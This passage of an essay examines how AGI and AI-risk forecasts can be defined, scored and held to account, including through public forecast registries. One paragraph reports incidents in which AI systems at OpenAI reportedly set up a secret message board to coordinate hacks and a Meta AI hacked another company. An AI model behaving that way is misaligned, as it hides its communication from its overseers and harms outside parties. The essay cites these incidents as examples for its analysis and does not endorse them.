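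Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would manage every task within a certain number of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, or about 2057. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 50%, and their answer was 17 years, or about 2040. The survey's estimate of 2047 combines the two.

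| What has to happen | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four fairly easy tests | Metaculus users, mid-2026 | September 2027 |
| One AI system passes four harder tests | Metaculus users, mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Most of a panel agree that affordable AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
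| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Definitions don't explain all of these differences, since different people answered in different years. But users of the same website gave the two earliest dates at about the same time, and those dates are still three years apart.

Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, makes nine predictions for the following twelve months, and the last is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will know how to mark it. Unusually, the report includes marks for its own previous ten predictions, with two counted as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But its rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

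### Tests, a philosopher or a panel

Metaculus settles its AGI questions with lists of tests. For *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), one system must pass a fairly weak Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell it from a person), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that the business professor Ethan Mollick considered every test but the game passed. But Mollick credited three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, with one test each, and the question requires a single system to pass all four.

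The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Both questions were still open in the summer or early autumn of 2026, according to Metaculus.

The median for the harder question was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, and November 2030 by mid-2026. The criteria did not change, so these shifts must reflect changes in forecasters' opinions. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, a period that included the first big AI results in mathematics, the median for the easier question moved only six weeks earlier, from 17 October to 3 September 2027. This is most likely because the remaining obstacles have little to do with how capable AI is. A company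 would have to put one system through all four tests, including an Atari game from the 1980s, and it has little to gain from doing so.

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on one person's judgement, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Bostrom can assess a system that nobody foresaw and reject one that was built to pass tests. But he might also stay silent or change his mind about what AGI means. The superforecasters' 1% forecast therefore reflects their beliefs about both AI and Bostrom. Someone could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still say 1% because they think a philosopher would be slow to affirm that it is AGI.

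LEAP leaves the decision to a majority of its own panel. The result depends less on one person's habits, but each member still has to interpret the definition, and forecasters have to guess how the members will interpret it. The tests are the easiest of the three methods to check, but also the most likely to measure the wrong thing. For a government, a panel required to publish its reasons would probably be best.

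### Why risk is harder

Extinction is the clearest case of a forecast that nobody can score properly. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters give it 1%. If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance is 10% and says so will get a Brier penalty of 0.01, while someone who says 0% will get none. If humanity goes extinct, the penalty for saying 0% would be much larger, but nobody will be left to score the forecast. Even a proper scoring rule therefore rewards forecasters for claiming to be certain that humanity will survive.

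The five-year period also needs a defined starting point. If it starts when a system passes Metaculus's tests, and that system isn't very general, the question will cover the wrong five years. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, traders put the chance that the tests were too easy at 76%, though very few people had traded.

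Lesser events are hard to interpret unless forecasters set a threshold beforehand. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander mentioned several AI hacking incidents in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. OpenAI had disclosed that its rogue AIs set up a secret message board to coordinate hacks, and Meta had reported that one of its AIs hacked another company. Someone who had predicted a "serious loss of control" could cite these incidents as confirmation, while a sceptic could answer that the companies noticed and that society carried on as before.

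It will also be hard to say what role AI played. Most attackers will soon use AI, as they already use search engines, so a forecast of "an AI-assisted attack" will come true even if AI made little difference. To resolve a forecast of an attack that would have been impossible without AI, somebody has to work out what the attackers could have done on their own. Investigators couldn't settle the origin of covid after five years, and an AI disaster might be caused by a careless company, a hostile government and a software fault together.

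Capability tests avoid the argument over causes, but they become less useful as models improve. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the best score by the end of 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test released in 2025, was 96.5%. Anyone who had chosen that test as a warning sign for 2030 would already need another. Researchers can keep writing new tests and hold some of them secret, but then a forecaster can't name the test in advance and has to trust whoever writes it.

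### Scoring forecasters before the disaster

One partial solution is to divide the disaster into steps and forecast each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI will be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus by 2030, a 10% chance that someone will then try, and a 2% chance that the attempt will kill a million people. Multiplying these gives a 0.08% chance of the disaster. If AI reaches that ability, the chance rises to 0.2%, and the 40% forecast can be scored.

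Another forecaster might give the same 40% and 10% but think an attempt would have a 50% chance of killing a million people. That raises the total to 2%, 25 times the first forecaster's figure, yet the two will have identical scores until somebody makes an attempt. Early indicators test the early steps, but people who disagree about catastrophe often disagree about the last step. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

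The best indicators may also be private. RAND's researchers think the most relevant sign of a sudden jump in AI's abilities is how much of AI research is already automated, and that the leading companies are best placed to measure it. Those companies may not want to share what they find, because it could help their competitors or attract regulators. Forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting programs.

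A panel can resolve a bet when the facts remain unsettled. Alexander won $250,000 this way in a bet about the origin of covid. Superforecasters leaned towards a natural origin, and he bet that two years of new evidence would not lead them to favour a lab leak instead. In 2026 they still leaned towards a natural origin. He admits that he was betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the merits of the case. He thought decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after a controversial event. The panel settled the bet on time, but it measured whether opinion had moved, not where the virus came from.

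Thresholds depend less on opinion. Forecasters can predict how many deaths an official inquiry will attribute to an AI failure, or how a model will do in a laboratory trial. Incident counts miss whatever companies and governments keep secret, and may rise only because reporting improves. Trials miss most of what turns an ability into a risk, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to link ability to risk. If ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there will be about one success a century. If a trial shows that AI triples the success rate, the expected number rises to three a century. But the trial measures only the increase, so somebody has to estimate the number of groups and their original success rate separately. AI may also encourage more groups to try.

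The economist Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which doesn't depend on whether the event happens. The organisers put the same question to two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person for accurately predicting the other group's typical answer. If everyone assumes that the other group is capable and has seen the same evidence, each person's best guess at its answer is their own honest estimate. The organisers can score people within weeks, even on questions about extinction.

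The RAND Forecasting Initiative tried a simpler version on covid in 2021, with one crowd instead of two. Forecasters gave their real beliefs about a laboratory origin on an unscored question, and the average was 35%. On a scored question, *What will be the consensus crowd forecast on October 1, 2021* (2021), they earned points for predicting that average, and they gave a 64% chance to the correct range of 30–40%. They predicted their own average quite well, but this is not evidence about the origin of the virus. The organisers admitted that anyone could cheat by entering a false belief on the unscored question to move the average towards their own prediction, and asked people not to. Having separate groups answer the two questions would mostly prevent this.

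Using separate groups would not fix the larger weakness of reciprocal scoring, which is that it penalises people who know better than the other forecasters. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Someone who said 60% would have had a much better Brier score than someone who said 2%, but a worse reciprocal score. The method is therefore most useful for getting people to think carefully about evidence they share, and least useful for finding the few who have noticed something the rest have missed, though a government needs both for AI risk.

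### One warning as three forecasts

MI5's head, Ken McCallum, gave no probability or date when he warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, so the probabilities and dates below are only illustrations.

1. There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2027 Britain's AI Security Institute will publish a trial in which beginners with an AI model complete a harmless laboratory task, similar to part of the work on a weapon, at least twice as often as beginners with only a search engine. If the institute publishes no trial of this kind, the forecast lapses.
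2. There is a 15% chance that by the end of 2029 a British court will convict someone of trying to make a biological weapon, and that the judge's published remarks will say the person followed instructions from an AI model.
3. There is a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2031 a biological attack somewhere will kill at least 100 people, and that within a year at least three of five experts, named today, will say it would probably have failed without AI. An expert who doesn't answer counts as a "no".

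A stranger could check all three forecasts, but each covers only part of what McCallum meant. A model might help beginners do well at a harmless task but refuse to help with a dangerous one. The number of convictions depends partly on MI5's own work, because an undetected plot never reaches a court, and one that MI5 disrupts early may not either. The forecast about deaths is closest to what people fear, but its outcome will be the least informative. Even if the true chance were 5%, ten times the stated figure, the answer would still be "no" 19 times out of 20.

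McCallum's sentence also covered things not on the list, such as an attack on crops or livestock. None of the three forecasts would come true if a hostile government used AI to improve a secret weapon and kept it in storage, although that would greatly change the risk.

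## Would a public registry of forecasts make officials more accountable?

Somebody has to keep forecasts like these until they fall due and then publish the results. A forecast registry does this with a public, dated record that nobody can quietly alter. Four systems already do part of this work for other forecasts.

| System | Who enters forecasts | Who judges | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
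| Long Bets | Anyone who gives a name and pays a fee | The two bettors, or the site's owner if they disagree | The stakes go to the winner's charity |
| Metaculus | Anyone, often under a pseudonym | The site's staff | A worse public score |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | The office itself, by law | The office itself | A published explanation |
| Cosmic Bazaar | British officials who choose to | The organisers | A worse score, which the public can't see |

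The Long Now Foundation, a Californian non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, has run Long Bets, a public registry of predictions and bets, since 2002. The registry works best when the outcome is a number. Warren Buffett bet that a fund tracking the American stock market would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008, and nobody disputed his win. Rees and Pinker bet on the cause of an event and needed four extra years to settle it.

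Metaculus has many more questions, and a forecaster there can build up a long record. Its staff have cancelled about 8% of questions because the criteria or the data failed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The combined forecasts were well calibrated overall but biased in some of the areas that matter most. On yes-or-no questions about AI up to 2023, Metaculus's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, which is not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

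Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the economic forecasts on which the government bases its budget. Under a 2011 act, it must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. For seven years the OBR expected productivity growth to recover from the financial crisis, but growth kept falling short of its forecasts. In its October 2017 evaluation, the OBR announced that it would lower the forecast, and did so the next month. Nobody resigned over the error, though the OBR's chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 because the office had accidentally let people read its budget forecast before the Chancellor's speech.

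The British government started Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting site, in April 2020. A year later, according to The Economist, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made over 10,000 forecasts on it. The site may well make officials better forecasters, but it can't make them accountable to the public because the public never sees the results.

Only the OBR has to take part, and it assesses its own forecasts. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. By the same reasoning, whoever judges the forecasts should be independent of the people who made them.

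### What American law requires

A US law now requires officials to report on where advanced AI is heading. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025)) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up a steering committee led by his deputy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse "the forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI over several time horizons, and assess what America's adversaries may do with AI. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

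The lawyers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold list the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions, but it provides little accountability. The section doesn't require probabilities or dates, and it defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence. The committee could satisfy the law by summarising other people's forecasts. The section expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due, so nobody has to check the report later.

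The committee is free to do more, such as attaching ten forecasts to its January report, each with a probability and a deadline, and naming someone outside the Pentagon to score them.

### A list of the loudest claims

Outsiders can also keep a registry without asking the forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that logs the "loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 forecasts. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. The four misses were Hinton's about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's about computer code.

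The scored panels, and Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, mostly found that people had underestimated AI progress, but a reader who sees one success in five will conclude that AI is overhyped. Both can be right. Suppose 100 people forecast when some ability will arrive. Ten say within two years, 90 say in ten years or more, and it arrives after four. The median of all 100 forecasts was at least six years too late, but a list of widely quoted claims will show ten forecasts that were too early, because journalists will have quoted "within two years" for the better headline.

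The ledger's one success is the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave this a 2.3% chance. That was a far worse miss than many of the more prominent ones, but the ledger omits it because a low number in a research report draws little attention. The ledger credits the success to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the chance at 16% or more in a published 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, who put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but if he meant 16%, his Brier penalty is 0.71, and few people would count a forecast with that score as a success.

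Five results are also a small sample. If half of all loud claims succeeded, a list of five would still have at most one success about 19% of the time.

The ledger does some things properly. It states a grading rule for each forecast, links to archived evidence and keeps a dated history of changes. But its entry on Hinton dates from June 2026, nearly five years after the first deadline, so whoever wrote the grading rule already knew the result. The rule isn't Hinton's claim, either. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and the ledger checks whether it had displaced them. Two AI models then confirmed the verdict, which helps little if the rule is wrong. The September issue even gives, as its main measurement for a forecast due in 2021, somebody else's projection of how many radiologists there will be in 2055. (It also cites a real count, which rose 17.3% between 2014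 and 2023.)

The AI Forecast Ledger's 15 August issue, published at a different web address, included a twelfth forecast, "Agents earn revenue", which was still pending. It isn't among the 11 forecasts in the September issue. There may be a good reason, such as a claim too vague to mark, but a registry should keep a withdrawn forecast on the list and state why it was withdrawn. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it was removed to tidy the list or to hide a bad forecast.

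### Ninety per cent of which code?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Later in the event, speaking about AI's effects more broadly, he said "I could just be wrong", according to the council's transcript.

The AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's 90% forecast as missed. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a Daring Fireball blog post written a year after the forecast by someone who had expected to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei was "only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile". The two verdicts differ largely because Amodei never said whose code he meant or how to count it.

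*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, interprets the first point in his favor and looks only at his own company. The post appeared about seven months after the forecast and drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Its estimate depends on whether one counts only code merged into the company's shared codebase or also code such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Nolan's (2026) *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* gives figures for other companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a later figure for Anthropic.

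| What is counted | Written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic, October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code in some Anthropic teams, October 2025 | About 90% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, October 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's code, January 2026 | 70–90% | Nolan |
| Merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | The Next Web |
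| Microsoft's code, April 2025 | About 30% | Nolan |
| American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub | About 29% | Nolan |

The last two figures can't settle the question, even though they look the most damning, because their data predate the deadline. Microsoft's figure is from five months before it, and the GitHub study, although published in January 2026, used data that stop around the start of 2025.

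Most programmers would take Amodei to mean merged code, and by that measure his forecast was wrong in September 2025 even for Anthropic, and surely wrong by much more for the whole industry. According to The Next Web, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits in February 2025. A forecast that the share would stay at, say, 3% would have been off by 47 points by October, while Amodei's was off by 40. A registry that marked his forecast only as "missed" would have given it the same mark if the share had stayed at 3%.

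Amodei's later statements made matters worse. In September he said the share of code written by AI at Anthropic was "70, 80, 90%". In October he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether this meant all its code, he answered "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Redwood Research objects to this more than to the original error, because Anthropic wants people to trust its statements about dangerous abilities. Other people's figures are also inconsistent. In January 2026 a senior Anthropic engineer said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI, while its spokesperson said 70% to 90%. The Decoder reported the May figure as over 90% in a headline and over 80% in the text.

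A registry entry would also have needed to define the measure, for example as "the share of lines merged at Anthropic during September 2025, which the company will publish with its method". That share still would not have shown how valuable the code was or how much more productive it made engineers. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value, and Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code.

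### Does keeping a record change what people do?

The most striking evidence that a public registry might make officials more accountable comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

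Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, naming the main outcome they would measure, but had registered none of the earlier ones. Without that commitment, a researcher could measure several things and present whichever came out best. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on something other than the main outcome, which suggests how much freedom the earlier researchers had to pick a favourable result. Forecasters do the same when they decide which code counts only afterwards.

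But registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop. Ordinary heart treatment had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish the cause. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared registered studies with similar unregistered ones and, to its authors' surprise, did not find fewer positive results among the registered ones. The registered studies did have larger samples. The effect may depend on how strict the system is. Positive findings seem to be rarer in registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan before anyone has results, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*.

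Even if registration caused the whole drop in heart trials, that would be only suggestive evidence that a registry would work for officials. A researcher who registers a trial promises to measure a particular outcome, but doesn't give a probability for it. Leading journals also refuse to publish unregistered trials, whereas an adviser who dislikes a registry can stop making forecasts.

Experiments on forecasters distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for whether they were right, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reasoned. In an early study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), people made better probability judgements when they expected to explain their method, but not when they expected to answer for their accuracy.

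A much longer experiment had different results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for process (how they made their forecasts), outcome (how accurate the forecasts were), both or neither. All the accountable groups beat the group that answered for neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at passing on what they knew, and their explanations made readers more accurate. Those who answered for both had much of each advantage.

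That is the best evidence for any kind of registry, but these forecasters could learn from questions that were resolved throughout the ten months. An adviser who forecasts AI in 2040 gets no such feedback, so somebody has to judge the reasoning behind forecasts for distant dates.

Unlike the two experiments, a study of the US Federal Reserve involved senior officials with careers to protect. In 1993 the members of the Fed's interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings for years, and the Fed then agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), compared the meetings before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared to discuss the economy, with more figures and a wider range of topics. But when the committee turned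 to policy, they joined in less and sounded more like the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat thought the gain in preparation outweighed the loss.

### Silence, easy questions and money

Officials who expect a registry to embarrass them may stop forecasting. Redwood Research worried that its own post would discourage company leaders from saying anything specific, and promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term predictions. Praise probably won't be enough to keep government advisers forecasting. The OBR keeps publishing forecasts after its misses because the law requires it to, and advisers would need a similar duty.

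Officials who can't stay silent may hedge. A proper scoring rule gives them a worse score on average for hedging, but that only deters those who care more about their average score than about one bad headline.

People who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. The State of AI Report, the investor's yearly review that ended with "AGI 2027", writes its own predictions and marks them. Of 69 from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The list doesn't appear to be padded with easy predictions, and few forecasters publish a record this candid. But comparing its 48% success rate with the AI Forecast Ledger's 20% reveals little about who understands AI better, because each compiler picked the entries in a different way. An official registry should put the same questions to everyone so that their results can be compared.

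Judging forecasts can be fairly quick. An expert who carefully checked 100 outcomes with help from AI took an average of 13 minutes each, and at that rate 200 forecasts would take about 43 hours. Forecasts with bad criteria take the longest, and people can spend years judging them.

Money is a more serious danger, because prizes and markets attract people with useful knowledge, and in government some of that knowledge is secret. In January 2026 an anonymous account on Polymarket made over $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, placed shortly before American forces captured him. Political opposition can also stop a market before it opens. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped a planned market on events in the Middle East after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. A registry for advisers can work without money. It should also avoid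 questions whose outcome the adviser controls, because someone might be tempted to delay a decision by a week just to get a good score.

### Letting AI write and judge the questions

AI can now do much of the clerical work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a paper by researchers at the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes how AI agents read news articles and company analyses and proposed questions about the following three months. Other agents added exact criteria, and others rejected questions that were vague, trivial or hard to check. About 14,000 drafts yielded 1,499 questions.

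Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro later judged each outcome, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the judges should have cancelled. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions were unusable, half the rate at Metaculus, and that the judges were wrong about 5% of the time, though the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

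Other experts who read 149 of the questions beforehand were more critical, rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The Gemini judges tended to rely on search-engine snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, and on their own they would not have cancelled any questions. These weaknesses would be a serious problem for an official registry, because the hard cases are those where the promised figures never appear.

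The questions were mostly about politics, regulation, markets and courts, with short deadlines and published answers. Nobody has shown that AI can write a good criterion for "loss of control" in 2032. For now, it makes sense to let AI draft questions and judge the simple ones, while a person checks any disagreement and a random sample of the rest.

AI may be more useful for producing competing forecasts. An adviser's score means little unless others have answered the same questions, and Alexander points out that until recently, hiring superforecasters to answer them took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. AI programs now match top human forecasters on standard questions, so a registry could cheaply publish a respectable competing forecast beside each official one.

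### A minimal design

A parliamentary committee could run a registry for a government's technology advisers with one or two staff. The evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Advisers must all answer the same ten questions a year, at least half of them due within twelve months | Strong that shared questions make scores comparable; none on compelling advisers |
| Each answer is a probability with a paragraph of reasons | Good for events months away, weak for events decades away |
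| Each question names the measure, the source, an outside judge and what happens if the data never appear | Indirect, from medical trials and disputed bets |
| AI judges first, and a person checks disagreements and a sample | One study, of short-range news questions |
| A trend rule and an AI forecast appear beside each answer | Good for events months away |
| Nobody can delete an entry, and revisions appear beside the original | No direct test |
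| Advisers explain their misses in writing, and nobody loses a job or wins a prize over one result | One large experiment supports answering for both reasons and results; only theory supports the rest |

Some answers would rest on secret information. The committee could keep those sealed until the deadline, or for five years like the Fed's transcripts, and publish a count of the sealed entries so that people would notice if one went missing. The registry would not cover television remarks like Clifford's, but an interviewer could ask whether a remark matched the adviser's entry.

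The scores would take years to become informative. At ten questions a year, four years would give only 40 answers. If an adviser's forecasts typically differ from the AI's by 20 percentage points, luck alone can move the difference between their Brier scores by about 0.03. Only a gap of more than 0.06 would then be convincing, and the gap would need to be wider if the outcomes are linked. Many advisers would have left by then, but the committee could ask for its first written explanation of a failed forecast within a year.
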